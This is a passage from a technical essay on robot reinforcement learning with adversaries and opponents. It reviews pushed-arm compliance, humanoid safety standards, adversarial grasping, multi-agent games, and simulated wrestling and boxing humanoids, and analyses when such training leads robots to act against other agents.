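The real arm was about twice as hard to move after training with pushes as after training without them. This comes close to directly measuring the danger that a robot that has learned to withstand forces may also resist a person more strongly. But the simulated hug showed the reverse, so training with pushes doesn't always make an arm stiffer. Lu and colleagues also don't describe a learned adversary behind the pushes, so the comparison doesn't show whether an adversary would make the arm stiffer still. The compliant controller was the gentlest in both tests.

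When somebody pushed the arm of either comparison robot, its torso shifted instead of its arm, and the robot often lost its balance. Both robots also squeezed a balloon so hard that they became unstable and dropped it, while the compliant robot held it with its force limit set to 5 newtons. On real hardware, forces occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons.

Yielding has to be adjustable because some tasks need firm contact. A person getting up from a chair needs support that doesn't collapse under load. In a simpler example from *Ctrl-F* (2026), a humanoid's hands slip off the box it is lifting unless they press into it. *Ctrl-F* therefore lets a planner command the force at each contact instead of setting only a stiffness.

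### What safety standards say about a pushed robot

Lu and colleagues chose limits of 5 to 15 newtons partly by comparing them with ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. The pain thresholds they quote from it are 160 newtons per square centimetre for the back and shoulder and 120 for the chest. On a contact area of a quarter of a square centimetre, 15 newtons produces 60 newtons per square centimetre, well below both thresholds. On the same area, the 24.59 newtons from the table would produce 98, also below both, and the 51.14 newtons would produce 205, above both. Such a small contact area is an extreme case, and the pressure would be far lower in a hug, with about 16 square centimetres of contact.

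A pressure limit addresses pain at the point of contact, but it doesn't determine how a balancing robot should move when somebody pushes it. If the robot stops resisting, it has to step away or fall, and it could fall on the person.

ISO 10218-1, the current standard for industrial robots, covers only industrial settings and excludes uses where the public has access (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British standards body, hosts a proposal for a new standard for balancing robots. According to the proposal, the ISO 10218 standards do not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM similarly argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and contact with untrained users.

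The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO says it will address all significant hazards in intended use and in specified kinds of foreseeable misuse. That could include a shove from a worker, but the public summary does not mention pushes or limit how hard a robot may push back.

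The draft excludes robots used outside industrial workplaces and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. If the H1 was at a public event, as the Chris Wabs channel supposed, this standard would not have applied to it. A separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, covers personal and commercial uses. Its revised version was awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO says the revision considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, but the public summary gives no contact limits.

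In ZDNet Korea's February 2026 article *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards of balancing robots. Cutting the power is a common way to stop a dangerous factory arm, but it can make a humanoid collapse onto the person it was hurting.

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, no dedicated ISO standard specifies how a balancing industrial robot should respond to a push.

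## Adversaries that have a body of their own

When a person or another robot shoves a robot, it could disturb their position and balance in return. Several research groups have trained robots against or alongside such opponents, while rewarding each robot only for its own task. Training can favour blocking the other agent or knocking it aside if that helps with the task. For this to happen, the robot must be able to change the other agent's state, gain from the change, and sense that state.

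### Shaking and snatching

In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained one arm of a real two-armed robot, Baxter, to pick objects off a table. A neural network received patches of a camera image and estimated, for each of 18 gripper angles, the chance that a grasp centred on the patch would succeed. The robot used these estimates to choose each grasp it attempted.

If the object came off the table, the adversary acted. The first adversary controlled the same arm and shook it, choosing from 15 combinations of hand orientation and direction. The second used the other arm to grip the object and pull, choosing from 36 combinations of nine grip positions and four angles.

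The grasping network learned from a target value for every grasp it tried. A failed grasp had a target of 0. For a successful one, the target was

$$y=1-\alpha\,\max_{u}\Phi(u)$$

where Φ(u) is the adversary network's estimate of the chance that its action u will dislodge the object, and α sets how much the adversary counts. Take α = 0.5. A grasp with an 80 per cent chance of being dislodged has a target of 0.6, and one with a 10 per cent chance has a target of 0.95. Both grasps lifted the object, but the network learns to prefer the second.

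During adversarial training the gripper squeezed with 7 newtons, a fifth of its maximum, which made weak grasps easier to break. The tests had no adversary and used ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries each. A try counted as a success if the robot lifted the object 30 centimetres.

| Training | Success with a weak grip | Success with a full grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
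| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The network without an adversary had trained on more grasps than the others, so extra data can't explain the others' advantage. Snatching added little at full grip, where the difference between 82 and 80 successes in 100 tries could be chance. The gains were also uneven. With a hand tool, successes at full grip fell from ten in ten tries to six.

The grasping arm could hardly act on its adversary. It used a picture of the table to choose where and at what angle to grasp before the adversary moved, and then held on. It never saw the second arm and could not pull back or push it off. Its training target rises as the adversary's predicted success falls, so it had a payoff for acting against the adversary but lacked the reach and perception to do so.

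The network could still learn to block the second arm by gripping an object's only good handle, which leaves that arm nothing to hold. It could learn this from the target values alone, without ever sensing the other arm. Pinto and colleagues don't report such blocking, and a lifting test wouldn't reveal it.

*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used people as adversaries. The researchers told 25 participants to make a simulated Baxter robot fail, and each participant used a keyboard to pull one object in any of six directions. The robots then faced random pulls. Robots trained against a person kept hold of a stick in 67 per cent of trials on average, compared with 54 per cent for those trained against a learned adversary and 18 per cent for those trained without an adversary. With another object, the half-nut, the kind of training made almost no difference.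 Overall, people were not significantly better adversaries than the learned one. One participant stopped making the pulls that the robot found difficult, apparently to help it.

The robot had learned where to put its gripper, though another participant wrote that it had learned "to win over me". The simulation contained only the participants' pulls on the object, not their bodies, so the robot had nobody to act against.

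### One arm with two drivers

In Laux, Arenz and colleagues' *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling* (2020), the adversary uses the protagonist's body rather than one of its own. The task comes from waste sorting. A seven-jointed arm holds an S-shaped piece hooked into an O-shaped one and has to separate them without a collision.

Engineers can set up only a few tangles by hand, so a controller may learn those and fail on others. To create more, the adversary drives the arm for a fixed number of steps (1, 5 or 20 in the experiments) and then hands control to the protagonist. The adversary earns more reward when the protagonist's own network predicts a lower return from the arm's new position. The protagonist earns 1 point when the centres of the two pieces are half a metre apart. It loses a little for large movements and much more for a collision, especially an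 early one.

The ordinary controller succeeded in 17 per cent of simulated trials on four tangles not used in training, and the best adversarially trained version succeeded in 39.7 per cent. On the real arm, the rates were 10 and 41.7 per cent, though the second figure has a standard error of 17 points. The arm experiments included no comparison with random starting moves. A simpler maze experiment did, and the random adversary barely helped. The learner reached the goal from 27 per cent of starting points with no adversary, 28 per cent with a random one and 51 to 59 per cent with a learned one.

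The adversary finishes before the protagonist acts, leaving behind only the arm in an awkward, tangled position. The protagonist senses only the seven joint positions, which would be the same if a technician had put the arm there. The protagonist cannot reach the adversary, just as it cannot reach a bodiless force, so the arm could not have learned any behaviour aimed at the adversary.

### Two arms and one block

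*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used the same training method for adversaries with and without a body. The adversary without a body added its own commands to the joints of a robotic claw that had to turn an object. On the real claw, under the strongest random joint noise tested, the adversarially trained controller succeeded in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent for an ordinary controller.

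The other adversary was a second robot arm, used only in simulation. The two arms faced each other across a table. The protagonist had 50 time steps to pick up a block and move it to a target position, and earned reward only for finishing. The adversary earned more reward when the protagonist earned less. Both policies acted on the state of the shared scene, which presumably included both arms.

When the block started near the adversary, the adversary learned to reach it first and push it off the table. When the block was nearer the protagonist, the adversary stretched its arm across the protagonist's path. The adversarially trained protagonist succeeded about half the time against these tactics. A comparison arm, trained with the other arm locked in place, succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. When the other arm moved at random, the adversarially trained protagonist did slightly worse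 than the comparison arm.

In a list of other skills the arms had learned, Jian and colleagues mention that the protagonist sometimes pushes the adversary's gripper away to get the block. None of the grasping or disentangling robots could have done this. This protagonist could move the other gripper and reach the block once the gripper was gone, and it probably had the gripper's position among its inputs. Its reward had no term for the other arm and no penalty for touching it.

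The observation is important, but the evidence is limited because Jian and colleagues don't count how often it happened. The arm may have been heading for the block and shoved whatever was in between, as a walker might push through a lighter robot in its lane. Or it may have pushed the gripper first to clear the way. Only the second explanation would make the shove opponent-directed. To tell which is right, an experimenter could hold the gripper still just beside the direct path and see whether the arm leaves that path to push it. Even then, a detour would suggest that adversarial training caused the behaviour only if the comparison arm shoved the gripper less often.

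### An obstacle that follows the robot

Penalizing contact can teach a robot to dodge. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree GO1, to cross a room while a box slid sideways in front of it. The adversary set the box's sideways speed and earned reward for keeping the box level with the robot. Its choices were almost random at first and gradually became less so, on the same principle as the falling temperature described earlier.

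The robot's inputs include its distance from the nearest obstacle, and it loses 10 points for each step in which it collides with one. The robot learned to walk around the box. In a room with two extra fixed obstacles, it scored 0.39 on the developers' measure of robustness. A robot trained against a learned adversary without the gradual sharpening scored 0.13, and robots trained with a stationary or randomly moving obstacle scored 0.

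Walking round the box is defensive, but the robot could also feint. Because the box follows it, the robot could step left, draw the box left, and then pass on the right. This would work by putting the adversary in the wrong place, and it would meet all three conditions without any contact. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues don't report feints.

The collision penalty also wouldn't deter shoving if a shove gained the robot more reward than it lost. The robot earns 10 points for every step it spends within half a metre of its target. If the box could be shoved aside and a collision didn't end the episode, a robot that reached its target two steps sooner with a one-step shove would lose 10 points and gain 20, ignoring the discount.

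### Hawks, doves and apples

Forceful behaviour can also appear with no disturbing adversary. In Reddi and Vinnicombe's *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (2025), two agents cross a 64-by-64 grid, either head-on or at right angles. Each receives a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every time step, and a large penalty for a collision. Each sees where the other is. Neither gains directly from the other's delay.

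The two agents start from symmetrical positions, but one learned to go straight across and the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the reward first took the straight route. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare the result to Hawks and Doves, a 1973 model of animal conflict in which aggressive and peaceable strategies meet.

The rewards explain why the roles are stable. Say that going straight past a yielding partner earns 10, avoiding the partner earns 9, and a collision costs 50. If the other agent always goes straight, yielding is better, because 9 beats −50. If the other yields with probability q, going straight is better when

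$$10q-50(1-q)>9$$

which means q must exceed 59/60, or about 98 per cent. An agent facing a reliable yielder therefore does best to keep going. With a collision penalty of 500, the threshold rises to 99.8 per cent, and a partner that always yields still meets it. The penalty deters collisions, but it also gives the second agent a strong reason to get out of the way, which is what makes the pushy role pay.

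The conditions of reach, payoff and perception are all met here, but the hawk's behaviour isn't quite directed at its opponent. It would presumably take the same straight line across an empty grid. The dove loses time because it has learned to expect the hawk. In a doorway, the hawk's behaviour would still look like bullying, and two hawks from separate training runs would probably collide, since neither had ever needed to give way.

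*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an older experiment in which agents could disable a rival, which goes further than taking the right of way. In its Gathering game, two agents on a grid earn 1 point for each apple and nothing for hitting each other. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a removal lasted longer.

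Suppose one apple reappears every ten steps and two players share the apples equally. Removing the other player for 100 steps then gives a player five extra apples and takes only a few steps of aiming. If apples reappear faster than one player can pick them, removal gains nothing. The agents are simple ones on a grid, and the measure is how often they fire, including misses. Still, the result is good evidence that a reward for an agent's own task can teach it to disable another agent, without any training against disturbances.

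### Design choices that keep a robot defensive

The three conditions sort the experiments fairly well:

| Set-up | Reach | Payoff | Perception | Behaviour towards the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second arm snatches a grasped object | Almost none, apart from the choice of grip | Yes | No | Holds on |
| Person pulls by keyboard | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Holds on |
| Adversary drives the arm first | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | None possible |
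| Two arms, one block | Yes | Yes, by clearing the way | Presumably | Sometimes pushes the gripper away |
| Box that follows the robot | Yes | Yes, by clearing the way | Yes, as a distance | Walks round |
| Two agents crossing a grid | Yes | Yes, if the other yields | Yes | One goes straight, one yields |
| Apple gathering | Yes | Yes, when apples are scarce | Yes | Disables the rival |

Having the robot and its adversary act at different times within each episode can put the adversary out of the robot's reach. The grasping robot has finished choosing before its adversary starts, and the disentangling robot starts after its adversary has finished. Training the two networks in turns is not enough. Jian and colleagues froze one arm's network while the other learned, but both arms still moved at the same time over the same table, and the pushing appeared anyway. Strict turns within an episode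 also have a drawback, since a robot that can't move during the attack can't learn to tighten its grip or recover its balance.

Hiding the other agent from the protagonist's view rules out opponent-directed behaviour only if the protagonist can't detect it in another way, and a robot with joint sensors can feel a collision. A robot that can't see others also can't learn to walk round them, so this is a poor choice for a robot that will work among people.

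A penalty for contact leaves reach and perception alone and makes force expensive. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, varied the price in simulated traffic on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. One policy drives all the moving vehicles, and each vehicle earns 0.25 points for every waypoint on its own route. Hitting another vehicle costs

$$C\,(1+0.1v)$$

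where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each vehicle and included in the policy's inputs. At 10 metres per second, a collision costs 2 points when C is 1, as much as eight waypoints earn. When C is 0.1 it costs 0.2, less than a single waypoint. Sisask and colleagues describe some of the resulting drivers as avoiding collisions at all costs and others as largely ignoring them.

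The policy also learned to give way, although nothing in its reward concerned stop signs. Sisask and colleagues set the collision penalty to its maximum and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in another simulator. In 62 per cent, no other vehicle required the car to wait. In 24 per cent, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The sample excludes cases where the car stopped correctly, so it understates how often the policy yields. Still, even the highest penalty used in training did not stop some cars from forcing their way through.

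## Contests in which robots are rewarded for beating each other

In the Tartu traffic simulation, a car gains from another car's trouble only if the other car is in its way, whereas in a wrestling match each robot is rewarded for defeating the other. Each robot can also push its opponent and receives the opponent's position as an input, so reach, payoff and perception are all present from the start.

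### Four games and what they reward

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated robots in four two-player games. Each robot was either a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints or a humanoid with 17.

| Game | Aim | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side first | Winner +1000, loser −1000; both −1000 if neither arrives |
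| You Shall Not Pass | One robot runs for the far side, the other blocks it | Runner +1000 or −1000; blocker +1000 for a successful block if it ends on its feet, 0 if it ends on the ground, −1000 if the runner gets through |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Winner +1000, loser −1000; both −1000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | One robot shoots at a goal, the other defends it | Winner +1000, loser −1000; a successful defender gets 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for staying upright |

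Each robot receives its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's relative position and joint angles. In sumo, it also receives the time remaining and each wrestler's distance from the edge of the ring. A wrestler can therefore respond to an opponent's raised leg before being touched, which the walker with 17 inputs could not do.

Sumo isn't strictly zero-sum, because a draw costs each wrestler 1,000 points. This changes how a wrestler should play. Suppose it can either hold its ground until time runs out, or attack and settle the bout, winning with probability p. The expected reward for attacking is

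$$1000p-1000(1-p)=2000p-1000$$

If a draw were worth 0, attacking would raise a wrestler's expected score only when p, its chance of winning, was above one half. With a draw at −1000, attacking raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of winning. A wrestler that resists every push but never topples its opponent scores no better than one that leaves the ring in the first second.

The original rules favour contact in another way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that a bout counted as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it, so a robot earned nothing by waiting for the other to trip.

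### From standing up to knocking down

An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and practically never wins, so a reward for winning gives it nothing to learn from at first. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a simpler reward s_t for basic movement and gradually replaced it with the contest reward R:

$$r_t=\alpha_t\,s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

The last factor means that R arrives only at the final step T. The weight α falls from 1 to 0 during the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. In sumo, s_t rewards the robot for staying upright near the centre of the ring, with small deductions for effort and hard impacts. Once α reaches 0, only the result of the bout counts. The robot never earns anything for a tackle or a blow in itself.

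The opponents come from *self-play*, in which a policy trains against copies of itself or a partner that learns alongside it. Training against only the opponent's newest version worked badly because one side tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues instead drew opponents at random from earlier stages of training. When they later matched humanoid wrestlers trained in different ways, those that had faced only the newest version won 25 per cent of their bouts, while those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63 per cent.

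The humanoid wrestlers developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another training run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other to step aside at the edge of the ring. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker raised its hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. The kicker learned to mislead the defender by moving quickly left and right near the ball. Bansal and colleagues also list tackling among the skills. They describe these behaviours from videos without counting them, and note that different random seeds often produced different behaviour.

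In Run to Goal, a robot is never rewarded for its opponent's fall, but a fallen opponent cannot win the race. The ants learned to block each other and to topple the opponent with their legs. The humanoids had the same contest reward but mostly avoided each other and ran, with an occasional hard bump. The difference is probably because an ant can trip its rival with one leg and stand on the other three, while a humanoid that collides with anything is likely to fall. Bansal and colleagues don't test this explanation.

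Head-butting an opponent out of the ring is opponent-directed behaviour, since it depends on where the other robot is and works by making that robot lose. It isn't evidence of an aggressive disposition, because the robot earns 1,000 points for doing it.

One comparison by Bansal and colleagues shows how much the fighting depended on the reward. They trained some robots with a permanent movement reward in addition to the contest reward. These wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, but they lost by a clear margin to wrestlers whose movement reward had faded out. Winning would still have earned them 1,000 points, but a humanoid received 5 points for each step it stayed upright, so 200 steps of standing were worth as much as a victory, before deductions. The robots learned to earn these easier points first and apparently never learned much more.

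### What wrestling does for balance

Bansal and colleagues then tested a humanoid wrestler in wind, with no opponent in the ring and all the inputs that normally describe the opponent set to zero. After 50 calm steps, a gust hit the robot every 50 steps. Each gust lost a tenth of its force at every step and had almost died away when the next one arrived. The gusts blew towards the centre of the ring in half the trials and away from it in the other half. A trial ended when the robot fell or left the ring, or after 500 steps.

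For comparison, they tested a humanoid that used the same type of network but had learned to walk on its own. The gusts came from in front or behind. The table gives the average number of steps before failure over 200 trials, with standard deviations.

| Force of each gust | Trained in sumo | Trained to walk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 |
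| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 |

The wrestler had never encountered wind before, yet it lasted about twice as long as the walker at forces up to 400. At 600, the difference was much smaller. After the first 50 steps, which were without wind, the wrestler lasted about 73 more steps and the walker about 45.

Wrestling clearly gave the robot good balance, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The walker had learned to move forwards, and a humanoid in mid-stride is easier to knock over than one standing still. Early in its training, the wrestler had earned points for standing, and its task was still to stay on its feet. A humanoid trained to stand still under random pushes would have been a fairer comparison, and might have done at least as well as the wrestler.

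The test could not show whether the wrestler would attack anyone, because it was alone and Bansal and colleagues measured only how long it stayed up. The zeros are also an odd way to represent an empty ring, because a relative position of zero literally means that the opponent is exactly where the wrestler is, which can't happen in a bout.

The experiment also tests transfer in only one direction. A robot learning to topple opponents has to withstand their pushes, but a robot can learn to withstand pushes without toppling anyone.

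### Winning by lying down

These policies balanced well in wind, but they were not hard to beat. Gleave and colleagues froze the finished policies that Bansal and colleagues had released and trained new opponents against them. Pinto and colleagues had used a similar test, freezing a protagonist and training a new adversary against it, but the adversary in Gleave's version has a body. Its only reward came at the end of each game and was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

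The frozen victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The new opponents trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as long. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, and the new blocker stopped it in 86 per cent. The new blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

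To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed value for the blocker's position, so that it no longer received any information about what the blocker was doing. These are the shares of games that each blocker won:

| Runner's information about the blocker | Ordinary blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Actual position | 47% | 86% |
| Fixed value | 78% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see an ordinary blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had been winning by putting its body into positions that, when the runner saw them, caused the runner's network to choose bad movements. A limp blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of games, so training had found particular postures that worked against this runner, not merely unfamiliar ones.

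Lying down doesn't work in sumo, since a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of bouts while trying to tackle it. The victim, trained by ordinary self-play, did the attacking in these bouts, while the adversary, trained specifically to make it lose, hardly did anything. Against the other two victims, kneeling won 62 and 45 per cent of bouts, less than the best ordinary opponents won.

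Rewarding a robot for another's failure therefore doesn't have to produce violence. The reward favours any behaviour that causes the failure, and training tends to settle on one that is easy to find. The prone blocker's behaviour is still directed at its opponent, because it works only by making the runner do worse, but an observer watching for blows and shoves would miss it.

Further training did lead to contact, though. Gleave and colleagues next trained the runner against the prone blocker, whose success rate fell to about 10 per cent. They then trained another blocker against the improved runner, using the same reward as before. It won at least as often as the first had, but by lying where the runner would trip over its body rather than by confusing the runner.

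This is awkward for anyone who trains robots against embodied adversaries to make them robust, because practice removed one weakness but pushed the next adversary towards contact. A runner that trained only against the prone blocker also lost its ability to handle the ordinary one. Training against both mostly prevented this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48.

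### Rules that make attacks worthwhile

Physical attacks also depend on smaller details of the rules. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a game in which two discs move around a flat room. Each has a short-range weapon and limited health, which it can restore by picking up items. A circular safe zone shrinks until it disappears, and a disc outside it steadily loses health, so neither can survive indefinitely. The discs are far simpler than robots, but the rules are easy to vary.

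Fanti trained players under four sets of rules for 10 million steps each and counted the kills. Under all four, a player earned 1 point for each step it stayed alive.

| Additional rules | Episode ends when | Kills |
|---|---|---|
| None | both players are dead | Below one per episode, but the most of the four |
| −1 for each step spent dead | one player is left | Almost none by the end of training |
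| The same, with boxes in the room | one player is left | Close to zero |
| The same, with +100 for a kill and −100 for dying | one player is left | Close to zero, rising slowly |

The players attacked most under the rules that offered no reward for killing. Under those rules, they didn't hunt each other, but they nearly always struck when the opponent came within range. Under the second set of rules, players used the weapon freely when nobody was near and almost never used it when the opponent was in range.

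This is mostly because the second set of rules ends the episode when a player dies, so a player that kills its opponent also stops earning points. The survivor finishes just 1 point ahead of the player it killed, and both lose everything they could have earned afterwards. Under the first set, the survivor goes on collecting points. Fanti sees no clear incentive to attack under those rules, but a dead opponent can't strike back or take the health items, so attacking may have had a small benefit.

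The result for the fourth set of rules is harder to explain. Fanti argues that surviving was worth more than the bonus for a kill. But the players were trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so even an endless stream of survival points is worth only

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^{t}=100$$

at the moment of decision. A safe kill pays 100 immediately, and also removes the player most likely to inflict the 100-point penalty for dying. By this calculation, attacking should have paid whenever it was safe. The risk of losing the fight probably held the players back, and so did their clumsiness, since under these rules they often failed even to stay in the safe zone. Kills were still rising slowly when training stopped, so longer training might have produced many more.

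Fanti also tried two teams of two, so that killing one opponent no longer ended the episode. Players attacked almost any opponent who came within range, even with no bonus for kills. This fits the explanation that single players were deterred from attacking each other because a kill would end the episode. Kills remained rare in the team games, partly because the players learned to spread out across the room.

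Leibo and colleagues' apple gatherers had likewise attacked more when removing a rival gained them more apples. Designers cannot reliably predict how violent players will be from the size of the bonus for harming an opponent, because what happens after the opponent is gone can matter more.

### What a boxing robot copies and what it learns

The wrestling robots in Bansal and colleagues' simulator learned every movement from scratch, but developers of boxing humanoids have mostly copied punches from people. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three stages to train a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints.

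1. A network learns to reproduce the recorded movements of professional boxers. The recordings comprise 46 clips, about 14 minutes in total, and include punches, defensive moves and footwork.
2. A second network compresses these movements into a code of 32 numbers. A decoder turns any such code, together with the robot's current posture, back into joint commands.
3. A third network learns to choose the codes. It first practises punching an opponent that only stands there, and then trains by self-play against another boxer that is learning too.

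The third network receives the positions of its boxer's fists relative to the opponent's torso, and of the opponent's fists relative to its boxer's torso. This lets it control when and where its boxer punches, while the form of the punch comes largely from the recordings. An extra reward for moving like the recorded boxers keeps the movements from drifting too far from theirs.

Unlike the sumo reward, RoboStriker's reward directly encourages blows. In the self-play stage, a robot gains 50 points for landing a clean punch and loses 8 for taking one. It also gains 0.3 points for each newton of force on its opponent's torso and loses 0.3 for each newton on its own. Making the opponent fall earns only 0.3 points. Smaller rewards encourage the robot to face its opponent, approach it and throw fast punches at close range.

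These rewards don't add up to zero, although Yin and colleagues describe the bout as a zero-sum game. If each robot lands one equally hard punch, each gains 50 points and loses 8, a net gain of 42. Two robots that stand apart gain nothing from punches. The reward therefore favours exchanging blows over avoiding them, even for a robot that gets hit as often as it hits.

The developers also had to define a punch carefully. They warn that a simple reward for contact leads robots to push, lean or bump into each other, behaviour that is still directed at the opponent but is more like jostling than boxing. A punch therefore counts only if the fist is moving towards the opponent faster than the robot's own torso is, and both the fist and the opponent's torso register a contact force.

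The table shows how often the complete system beat versions trained in other ways in simulation. These win rates give some idea of what each stage contributes.

| How the opponent trained | Complete system's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play against random past versions | 68.5% |
| Self-play against the latest version only | 76.2% |
| Practice against a fixed opponent, no self-play | 84.5% |
| Punching practice on a standing opponent only | 95.4% |
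| Self-play without the punching practice | 98.5% |
| Self-play with direct control of all 29 joints | 100% |

Yin and colleagues say that each of these figures is an average over 20 bouts, but 20 bouts can only give multiples of 5 per cent, or of 2.5 per cent if a draw counts as half a win. Some of the figures are not such multiples, so they must come from more bouts or from some averaging that the paper doesn't explain. The large differences are probably real, but the smaller ones may not be.

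Landed punches distinguish copying from learned tactics more clearly. The robot that had only practised on a standing opponent already moved like the boxers, but against a moving opponent it landed 21 per cent of its punches and spent 45 per cent of the bout within range and facing the opponent. After self-play, the complete system landed 68.5 per cent and spent 82 per cent of the bout in range. Self-play therefore taught the robot to pursue a moving opponent and time its punches, which the recordings alone could not do.

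When it controlled all 29 joints directly, the robot struggled to stay upright and landed only 14 per cent of its punches. It could reach and perceive its opponent and was rewarded for fighting, but it was too unsteady to make much use of these advantages. A reward for fighting can teach a robot to fight only if its early attempts sometimes succeed.

### Seven minutes of training and 150 bouts

In *HoloBoxing* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues relied even more on copying than on learning. They froze HoloMotion v2, a general-purpose controller that makes the G1 follow requested movements, and trained a small network to choose which movements to request. Training the network took 7.0 minutes on a single graphics card, not counting the time spent training HoloMotion, preparing data and searching for good settings.

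The robot spent less than a minute of that learning from recorded movements, then about a minute and a half practising against a passive opponent, and just over four and a half minutes boxing against a copy of itself from the end of that practice. The copy was frozen, so it never improved. A version that trained for 21.4 minutes also boxed against a frozen copy.

The researchers then held a simulated league of 150 bouts between six policies, in which every pair met ten times. The six were the two main versions, RoboStriker, another released boxing policy called GGSD, and two versions of the seven-minute robot with a component removed. A punch scored a point if it was hard enough, and a robot that stayed down for three seconds lost by knockout.

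| Policy | Won–lost–drawn | Punches landed | Punches taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoloBoxing, 21.4 minutes | 41–3–6 | 327 | 64 |
| HoloBoxing, 7 minutes | 26–17–7 | 76 | 196 |
| RoboStriker | 28–22–0 | 337 | 29 |
| GGSD | 20–25–5 | 69 | 155 |
| 7 minutes, without the compressed movement code | 4–22–24 | 3 | 165 |
| 7 minutes, without imitation | 4–34–12 | 0 | 203 |

The robot that landed more punches did not always win. RoboStriker landed more than eleven times as many punches as it took, yet lost 22 of its 50 bouts. In its ten bouts against RoboStriker, the seven-minute robot landed 4 punches and took 85, but still won four times. RoboStriker fell six times in those bouts and the seven-minute robot fell twice. The seven-minute robot won four of its league bouts without scoring a punch.

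The number of wins is therefore a misleading measure of aggression, much as it was for the prone blocker. The falls also don't show that RoboStriker is unsteady in general. Ma and colleagues ran its released network in their own simulator without retraining it, and an unfamiliar simulator can upset a humanoid's balance.

The robot in the last row of the table had the same reward, frozen controller and number of practice steps as the seven-minute robot, but it skipped the stage of learning from recorded movements. It landed no scored punches in 50 bouts. In training this short, the robot could use the reward to refine a punch it had already copied, but not to learn one from scratch. Each version comes from a single training run, and with longer training a robot might well discover punching without recordings, as the wrestlers discovered head-butting.

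HoloBoxing also complicates the test for skill proposed at the beginning, which measures how much extra training a controller needs before it can reliably make another robot fall. HoloMotion is a general controller for movement, and a few minutes of further training turned it into a passable boxer. A controller can therefore quickly learn to fight just because it already moves well. To attribute quick learning to adversarial training, an experimenter would need to compare two controllers that move equally well, only one of which had trained against an adversary.

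### Fights between real machines

The boxing results above come from simulation. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show real G1 robots punching and defending, but the win rates and landing rates in the February version don't come from bouts between physical robots. In the August revision, they say they successfully deployed their combat policies on real humanoids. Ma and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they hadn't tested their own method for boxing on real robots.

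Watching two real humanoids fight doesn't reveal where the tactics come from. A person with a remote control may be choosing each punch, so that the robot's controller only has to perform the movement and keep the robot balanced. The robot may instead be playing back a fixed routine. Or a policy like RoboStriker's may be choosing punches based on the opponent's position, in which case the fight shows something the robot has learned about opponents.

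Moving the opponent helps to tell these cases apart. If the opponent steps aside and the robot keeps punching the empty spot, the robot is probably following a routine. If the robot turns and follows, either a policy or an operator is responding to the opponent, and the experimenter has to cut the operator's link to find out which. The robot also needs to know where the opponent is. A simulator supplies the exact location of both fists at every step, but a real robot has to estimate them with its own cameras or receive them from equipment around the ring. A policy that boxes well with perfect information may do much worse when its view is delayed or partly hidden.

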